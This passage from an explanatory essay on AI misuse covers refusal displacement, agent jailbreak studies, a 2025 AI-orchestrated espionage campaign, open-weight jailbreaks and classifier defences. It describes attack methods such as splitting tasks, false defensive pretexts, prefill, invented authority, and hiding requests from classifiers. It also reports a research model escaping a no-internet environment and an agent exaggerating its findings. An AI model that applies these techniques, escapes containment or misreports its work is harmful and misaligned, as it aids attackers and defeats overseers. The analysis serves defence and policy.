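where s is the number that still succeed in chat, m is the share of blocked attempts that move, and q is the share of those that succeed elsewhere. With s at 5, the total changes a lot with the other two numbers:

| Share that move (m) | Success rate elsewhere (q) | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 48 |
| 20% | 90% | 22 |
| 50% | 30% | 19 |
| 20% | 30% | 11 |

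A q of 30% could describe a model that never refuses but can do the job less than a third of the time.

Comparing 48 with the original 50 is unfair to the restriction, because chat was already refusing 50 attempts before it, and those people could have moved too. If half of them did and 90% of those succeeded, the earlier total was 72 or 73, so the restriction prevented about 25 successes. It would have prevented 45 if nobody ever moved. Displacement therefore removed a bit less than half of the benefit in this example.

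### People who carried on after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of displacement. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI thinks the campaign probably used Chinese models running on local machines.

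The refusal doesn't seem to have hindered the campaign much, but the campaign didn't achieve much either. OpenAI found YouTube videos with at most four views, and the most popular meme on one art site had 108. The wider effort employed hundreds of people, so it could probably have managed without an AI model. The case came to light only because the user came back. OpenAI can't distinguish someone who gives up after a refusal from someone who switches to a competitor for good.

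Other users mix models or change the request. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several groups that "hop between models", including one that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI also found that a Russian-speaking malware developer kept using ChatGPT after it refused direct requests. The developer asked instead for pieces of code that looked harmless separately, and probably assembled them afterwards.

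### Whether refusals carry over to agents

The nearest alternative to a chat window is often an agent built on the same model. An agent uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. If the agent's refusals are weaker than the chatbot's, restricting the chatbot sends people to a system that is easier to misuse and can do more for them.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 110 plainly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. Each task had several versions, and the agents used simulated tools, so no real emails were sent, for example. To score well, an agent had to not only accept the task but also complete it, using the right tools in a sensible order. The user sent only one message, and the agent then worked alone.

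Some models attempted most of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of them and GPT-4o mini refused 22%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%, but a slightly modified chatbot jailbreak reduced that to 17%. On the tasks it then attempted, it scored about as well as it did on harmless versions, so the jailbreak had not made it less capable. Some providers also let a caller force the model to use a tool, which can work like prefill because the answer starts with an action instead of a refusal. Forcing a tool call raised Claude 3 Haiku's average score on the harmful tasks from 11% to 34%.

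The researchers also rewrote some of the tasks so that a chatbot could answer them without tools. These are the refusal rates:

| Model | Agent, asked plainly | Chat, asked plainly | Agent, jailbroken | Chat, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

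The models refused more often in chat in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku with the jailbreak. Some of the gaps are small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests 44 tasks per figure, although the paper mentions 76. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was three tasks without the jailbreak and 19 with it. Part of the difference may also come from wording, because the rewritten requests weren't identical to the originals.

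Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap in a 2024 study of browser agents. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), GPT-4o without a jailbreak complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% when it controlled a browser. A set of attacks raised the browser figure to 100%. The survey also covers two results from 2025. A web agent complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks that its underlying model had refused every time in chat, and putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

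This looks like mismatched generalisation again. Developers had trained these models to decline harmful questions, but a request to click, send or run something was different enough to get past that training. So a product with no conversation can be easier to misuse than chat. All of the models are old, though, and developers have since had two years to train on agent tasks.

Newer evidence comes mostly from real misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, attackers had agents carry out or coordinate the work. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models. Strong safeguards may therefore work on agents too, but Fable 5 had been public for only about two months of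 that period. The misuse may also have moved between models within one company, with attackers choosing those that were easier to misuse.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

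The attackers claimed that they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. They wrote software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and only the attackers' software kept track of the whole plan. This method was a more elaborate form of the splitting that *Speak Easy* automated, but Claude did the work instead of explaining how to do it.

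Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything.

Anthropic detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, not because of any single request. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. The company then spent ten days working out the campaign's full extent, while banning accounts and warning the targets.

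Restricting the Claude chat app would not have affected any of this. Monitoring over time made a difference, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The account comes entirely from Anthropic, which sells the product and can see only what happens on its own systems, so it can't tell whether the group stopped after the bans or carried on with another model.

By September 2026 Anthropic was seeing this way of working among every kind of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download similar software. Attackers were also stealing other customers' API keys, which let them keep using the same model even if their own accounts were banned. One French-speaking activist used stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations, tracking 42 targets and getting into at least 14. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests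 blended in with those of the real owners.

Such keys most often come from customers who have left them exposed in apps, websites, public code or chatbots. Even if the garden shop never has a jailbreak, a developer could leave its key in the code of its web page. An attacker who found the key could then control everything an API caller controls, and the shop would be charged and blamed for the attacker's use.

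### Models with weaker safeguards

People who leave a well-protected model have easy places to go. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every harmful request that they asked plainly. They then tried three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
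|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already public for an older DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes | User's message |
| Invented identity with special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's message and system prompt |
| Prefilled safety check that approves the request | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the answer |

The jailbreak in the first row is the most worrying. Somebody had posted it on social media for the previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. It needs only a text box, so a person with no technical skill could use it. The researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek can still add filters to the API, but nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. FAR.AI's announcement gives neither the number of requests nor the method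 for judging the answers, but results this close to 100% leave little doubt that the safeguards failed.

Attackers did not need a jailbreak to use Kimi K3, another Chinese model, for cyber work. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, examined it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) or carry out attacks when it worked as an agent.

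So q, the success rate elsewhere, is close to 100% if success only means getting past the safeguards. It is lower if success means getting the job done, and here the Kimi K3 assessment points the other way:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete runs of that attack | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |
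| Flaws that it exploited to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so this comparison covers only what the models could do. An attacker who moved from one of those models to Kimi K3 in July 2026 would have lost a lot of capability. Still, K3 finished the simulated attack once, which the testers took as a sign that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself. The simulation had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a path open.

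### Why a restriction can still help

The simplest argument for restriction is this gap in ability, but the argument is weak when the work is easy. Nearly any current model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so for the garden shop's most likely kind of misuse, the benefit depends almost entirely on how many people give up instead of going elsewhere. The argument is strong for difficult work such as finding new software flaws, for which an attacker may need one of the best models. One criminal group that Anthropic tracked tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The group probably would not have tried so many ways if a free download had been just as good.

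The gap also closes with time, so a restriction mainly delays misuse. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed as well on a set of narrow cyber tasks as closed models released four or five months earlier. In 2025 they had lagged by six to ten months. Open models can be very cheap as well. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 on Claude Opus and $1.19 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at advertised prices.

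Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out whom such a delay affects. The paper is about whether to release a model's weights, but the same reasoning applies to any restriction that people can get around by finding a substitute. If a group finds one at a steady rate of λ per year, the share still without one after t years is

e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as small companies. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. Casual misusers hardly look for substitutes, so their rate is near zero and almost all of them would still have none. A restriction therefore holds back casual misusers the most, and it may hold back defenders more than it does the skilled attackers it is meant for.

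The delay is useful if defenders get a fix working before it ends. If both sides' waiting times follow this pattern, the chance of that is the attackers' average wait divided by the sum of the two averages. At Commey's rate, the attackers wait 12.6 months on average, so defenders who need an average of six months would finish first 68% of the time. If the attackers' average wait shrank to five months, the figure would fall to 45%. Commey warns, however, that the gap between two release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs to switch models, so AISI's figures can't be used directly in this formula.

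The strongest argument may be that many people don't try very hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack the skill or motivation to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and sees determined attackers as the concern. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI is less optimistic about people who have been refused, and expects most attackers to try several models until they find a weak one, give up or attract attention. Even this favours the defender a little, because every extra attempt takes time and leaves another record.

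### Why it may mostly burden honest users

The opposing argument is that serious attackers get around restrictions and everyone else has to live with them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that restricting individual products does little to prevent misuse once capable models are widely available. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that open-weight progress has already settled the debate over access to Anthropic's strongest models. Kimi K3's results a month later suggest that this was premature in June 2026. At the current pace, even a lag of a few months was the difference between fully exploiting 20 of 41 flaws and none.

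Safeguards do burden honest users, though. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its security team first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

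By Commey's account, OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing internally with reduced safeguards, so the safeguards on public products had slowed the victim but not the attacker. This was a single incident, and Hugging Face did not name the providers or measure how much time it lost. It recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having one's own vetted model ready for work they block.

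Suppose the 100 attempts at misuse in the invented example come among 10,000 requests, and the restriction also blocks 1% of the 9,900 honest requests, or 99 of them. If half the blocked attempts move to other channels and 90% of those succeed, the restriction prevents about 25 successful misuses, or one for every four honest requests it blocks. If nobody moved, it would prevent one for every two. Blocking four honest requests is worthwhile to prevent serious help with a weapon, but not to prevent a rude poem. People could reasonably disagree about a fraudulent email.

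### What data would settle it

Both sides are guessing at m. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, and three matter most here: how long skilled attackers take to find an adequate substitute, how much harm comes from people who would misuse a model only if it were easy, and how often and for how long safeguards block legitimate security work.

Providers already have some of the data they need from accounts they have banned. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If providers compared payment details, network addresses or reused prompts, they could estimate how many banned users turned up elsewhere within a month. This would miss anyone who moved to a downloaded model, and it would require strict rules to protect people banned by mistake. A provider could also introduce a restriction in some regions before others, then check whether misuse of its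 API and agents rose in the restricted regions. Fraud reports or recorded break-ins would be better measures because they include harm regardless of which tool the offender used, but they also rise and fall for other reasons.

An experiment could measure m and q more directly. In the previous section's proposed comparison of interfaces, paid attackers would have to stick with a form, a text box or a chat window. A second version should let them switch to any model they liked. Each attacker would get a few hours to complete a harmless stand-in for a harmful task, and the researchers would record who switched, how long it took and how good the result was. Paid attackers are more persistent than people who misuse models casually, so the experiment would probably overstate how many people move. It would also need a group of ordinary users whose pay didn't depend on succeeding.

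A restriction would be worth some inconvenience to honest users if most people stopped at the first refusal or got much worse results from other models. If they finished the task elsewhere in twenty minutes, the restriction would be hard to justify on public safety grounds. The garden shop could run a small test by asking a few people to try to get an off-topic program from its new form, and then from any free assistant they can find. They will almost certainly succeed with the free assistant, so the shop should judge the form by its effect on the shop's own costs, reputation and customers.

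## Adding safeguards around the model and handling a reported jailbreak

If the garden shop keeps its chat box, it has to accept that the model will sometimes answer requests it should refuse. The shop then depends on protections that still work when that happens, such as filters, checks on who is asking and people who investigate suspicious accounts. The model's provider runs most of these. The shop also needs a plan for handling a reported jailbreak.

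### Classifiers that read the question and the answer

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, separate models added to a chat model. One reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the chat model writes it and can stop it partway. Both learn from examples that another model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

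In an automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and required 23.7% more computation. People had spent over 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. When Anthropic put the improved version online as a public challenge in February 2025, a participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

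*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past this design. An attacker can scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, so that the request passes the input classifier and the model then reassembles the pieces. Or the attacker can get the model to answer in substitute words, so that the answer looks harmless to a classifier that checks it without the question. Both methods make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Developers can't count on this loss as a safeguard, because it varies between attacks and an attacker can look for one that weakens the model less.

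Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, so the team split the work into two stages. A cheap first stage checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a second stage for a more thorough check. The first stage can be oversensitive because it doesn't block anyone.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes the chat model's own internal activity at each token, ψ, and computes a score

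z = W · ψ + b

where W and b are numbers learned in training. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Since the chat model has already computed ψ, the probe is almost free. On an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic the probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges. The second stage then gave the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and a separate classifier's score a weight of 0.45. Combining them helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

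| System | Serious failures found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first row describes a later build of the 2025 design. A serious failure here is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found one such failure, and no method got detailed answers to all eight.

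The cost clearly fell, but the apparent gain in robustness from the last step is less certain. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

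The garden shop can't add a probe to a model it reaches through an API, because it can't see the model's internal activity. It could put a separate classifier around the model, but it would have to write its own list of forbidden content, since a classifier trained on weapons questions won't flag questions from someone planning to poison a dog.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Conventional refusal training teaches a model to look at a request and decide whether to help. An attacker therefore gains a great deal by making the request look innocent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a different kind of training, first used in GPT-5, that scores the content of the answer. In simplified form, the reward is

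reward = helpfulness × safety

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks how much energy it takes to set off a firework. A full technical answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle, leaves out the figures and points to the rules for licensed displays might score 0.6 and 1, for 0.6. (All these scores are invented.) The model learns to give the third kind of answer, and it doesn't have to guess whether the person is a technician or an arsonist.

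OpenAI reported that this made models safer and more helpful, especially on requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. The improvement appeared in controlled experiments as well as in comparisons between finished models, so it wasn't simply due to GPT-5 being a better model. But this is still learned behaviour, so an attack that defeats learned behaviour in general, such as prefill, may defeat it too. It also does little against splitting, where each answer is safe by itself.

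### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of flags that are correct: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

Harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so although the filter wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, more than 99% of its flags fall on innocent people.

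How much these false flags matter depends on what the provider does when the filter flags someone. Blocking an answer wastes a little of an innocent user's time, and blocking about 105 innocent users for each malicious one may be worthwhile if the filter covers biological weapons. The provider can reduce the inconvenience by offering a substitute answer, as Anthropic does when it passes Fable 5's blocked requests to an older model. Banning everyone the filter flags would be indefensible, because about 10,000 innocent people would lose access along with 95 malicious ones.

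Flagged conversations therefore need human review before anyone is banned. At five minutes each, 10,095 flags would take 841 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. A second automated check could shorten the list. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 86 malicious conversations and 100 harmless ones. This only works if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, because if both misclassify a novelist's crime fiction as malicious, that conversation will still reach the reviewers.

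A small operator can handle false flags much more easily. With 10,000 conversations a week, the garden shop would get about ten from the same filter, and one employee could read them all in an hour.

### Accounts, identity and access

Reviewers can learn more from an account's history than from a single flag. If each harmless conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 5% of innocent users with 50 conversations will have at least one flag, but only about 0.002% will have three or more. Real flags aren't independent, though. A toxicologist will set off a poison filter again and again, so repeated flags are a good reason for someone to look at an account, but not to close it automatically.

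In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company combines such measures. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, lists four layers:

- training the model to behave as intended
- limiting the files, tools and networks it can reach
- blocking dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring for unusual behaviour and responding to it

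OpenAI relies on different safeguards as more people get access to a model. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because the model's training is unfinished. It can't isolate a public product in the same way, so after release it relies more on the model's training, on classifiers and on investigating misuse that has already happened. AI agents and human reviewers look for people misusing the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for people copying a model by training another on its answers. These investigators can combine information from several accounts, so they may catch a request that someone has split across accounts.

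The same July incident that hit Hugging Face shows why OpenAI wants several layers of safeguards. An OpenAI research model got out of an environment that was meant to have no internet access, and the company concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models. Another safeguard is to delay release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its own safety standards.

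Identity checks let a provider be stricter with the public than with users it has vetted. OpenAI offers stronger cyber and life-science capabilities to vetted defenders and researchers through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind. Similarly, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. On Fable 5, Anthropic tries to block even everyday security work, such as authorised break-in testing, until it has better ways to limit that work to people it knows are legitimate.

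An operator choosing a provider can reasonably expect some of this already. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards along with its leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* stresses that each defence in the standard is already used in production by at least one developer.

### Managing misuse without a jailbreak-proof model

If attackers need many answers, a provider doesn't have to stop every one. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models, makes this argument about biological weapons. It assumes that a small group without top experts would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers to get past the difficult steps.

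The proposal is to remove most biology from the main model's training data and offer a second model trained on it. Users of the second model would have to show a passport and pay perhaps five times as much. Several monitoring models would check their exchanges, some given only the question, some only the answer and some a paraphrase, so that one trick would be unlikely to fool them all. Experts would read the most suspicious requests. Anyone they caught misusing the model would lose access permanently, and in serious cases the provider would tell the FBI.

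The monitors could then be fairly bad. Suppose they catch a skilled attacker's harmful request only 5% of the time, and the attacker needs 100 answers. The chance of catching the attacker before the end is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The retry formula from testing also applies to detection, because each extra attempt gives the attacker another chance to succeed and the provider another chance to notice.

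The figure depends heavily on the number of answers. It drops to 40% with ten answers and to 5% with one. Redwood Research acknowledges that an AI might help by providing a handful of really good ideas, but thinks these would probably not help much with building a biological weapon. For cyberattacks, it assumed that the danger lay in cheap labour on a large scale, so a provider could tolerate many thousands of bad requests. That assumption is out of date, because a single answer from a model that can find an unknown flaw in widely used software may do serious damage.

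The calculation also treats the requests as independent. An attacker who finds a method that gets past the monitors once can probably use it another 99 times, so the chance of being caught over all 100 requests might stay near 5%. Redwood Research hopes that a varied set of monitors, and the risk of a ban after each failed experiment, would make such a method hard to find. It proposes testing this by asking expert attackers to get 50 different harmful requests through without being caught. Even if the requests were independent, about one out of 200 groups of attackers would be lucky enough to finish all 100. Redwood Research therefore suggests closing the service, or making it much stricter, once more than three investigations are open.

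Bans also work less well when an identity is easy to steal. The activist who used other customers' API keys in 2026 would have been covered by those customers' identity checks. And detection can come too late, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected after some of the break-ins.

These measures reduce honest users' privacy. Redwood Research wants people to expect that requests to powerful models "aren't private", much like emails to a contractor. Anthropic went some way towards this with Fable 5 by requiring that it keep customers' data for 30 days, which it says does real harm to its relations with customers. Innocent people could also be banned. If experts read 1,000 suspicious requests and wrongly judge 1% of them to be attacks, up to ten innocent people lose access permanently, and for a biologist that might mean losing an important tool. I think the argument succeeds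 for a specialised service with known users and harms that take many steps. It is much weaker for a free public chatbot, where few people would accept a passport check to ask an everyday question.

### The Fable 5 episode

Even with quick detection, someone has to decide what to do about a reported jailbreak. In the best-known case so far, a dispute in June 2026, a finding by Amazon's researchers led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5.

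In its letter of 12 June, the government did not explain its specific concern. Anthropic gathered from officials that the concern was about the request to fix code, and the demonstration the company reviewed had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied, but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

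Over the next two weeks, Anthropic went through the evidence with the government and Amazon. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate an attack in only one case, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls.

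The patch alone may not explain that decision. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. It also describes a reported letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, notify the government of malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. Anthropic publicly promised earlier government access to new models and faster sharing of information about jailbreaks. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors influenced the decision.

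On the evidence that has come out, Anthropic was right about the severity. Whatever attackers lost when Fable 5 was removed, they could get from several other models that stayed online. The government's case for acting quickly was more reasonable, because on the first day it could not know whether a trick that worked for fixing code would also work for something worse. But a short restriction while the two sides checked would have been easier to defend than an immediate order based on nationality, which Anthropic could obey only by cutting everyone off.

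The new classifier also wrongly flags more requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so honest programmers are inconvenienced to close a gap that Anthropic considered minor. The 99% rate against the one reported technique may not hold for variations of it. Changing a tenth of the words made many of the old DAN prompts work again after OpenAI had patched them.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

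Part of the trouble in June was that the government and the company had no common way to describe what Amazon had found. Ordinary software has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic has been drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

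Raters score a jailbreak on four factors and add up the scores. If the first factor, capability gain, is zero, they stop and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Raters may raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

In an invented case, a researcher reports that pasting a paragraph of fake company policy before a request gets a hosted model to find unknown flaws in home routers and write working attacks on them. The method works on about one router in three. The researcher needed two months to find the paragraph and has told only the developer.

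| Factor | What raters ask | The router case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | High: it speeds up experts, and no public tool finds these flaws |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | Medium: many routers, but one kind of product |
| Ease of use | How much work is it to turn the method into an attack? | High: paste the paragraph and try a few routers |
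| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get the method? | Lowest: months of expert work, and still secret |

A middling total seems right, and I would raise it one level, to high, because the draft allows this for serious new flaws in widely used software. The rating could change quickly. If someone posted the paragraph on a forum, its discoverability score would rise from the lowest to the highest. If a free downloadable model could find the same flaws, capability gain would fall to zero and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0, even though the paragraph would still work. Amazon's finding would probably have scored at or near zero for the same reason.

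This dependence on what else is available makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but it means that each rating needs a date. It also lets a developer argue for a lower score by pointing to a competitor's weak safeguards. And because the scores are added together, a secret method that helps experts a lot can get the same total as a public one that helps them only a little, although a developer would want to handle the two very differently.

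The rating system that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 is also modelled on the one for software. As Ferreira reported, it grades capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four factors. Agreement on the factors is encouraging, but it doesn't settle who assigns the scores, which was much of the argument over Fable 5. The government wants its own method. In August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models and decided not to release it publicly.

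### Responding to a report

People who find jailbreaks often have no good way to report them. In August 2026, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete process for reporting one. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and co-wrote the article, has contacts at many labs, but he found that the labs still dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Since June, Anthropic has run a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and it says it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

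Someone who reports a jailbreak may also have broken the rules to find it. Under OpenAI's usage policies, updated in November 2026, people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. An operator should therefore get its provider's permission before attacking its own product, and promise not to punish anyone who reports a problem in good faith.

Suppose a customer tells the garden shop that its assistant will explain how to poison a neighbour's dog if the request is written as a scene from a play. The shop should first repeat the attack several times with the product's real settings, since a single success may have been luck. It should then find out which layer failed. If the model answered and the filter missed it, the shop can change the filter the same day. A weakness in the model's training has to be fixed by the provider, and other companies using the model need to know about it too.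 The shop should also search its logs, if it has kept them, for anyone else who used the method.

A garden shop loses little by temporarily refusing all plays that mention pesticides, and this crude block gives it time to work on a permanent fix. That fix has to pass two tests that the customer's report doesn't cover. The shop should try the same request as a short story, as a poem and in another language, to see whether it has blocked the method or only the wording. It should also ask which plants are poisonous to dogs, to check that the assistant still answers harmless questions.
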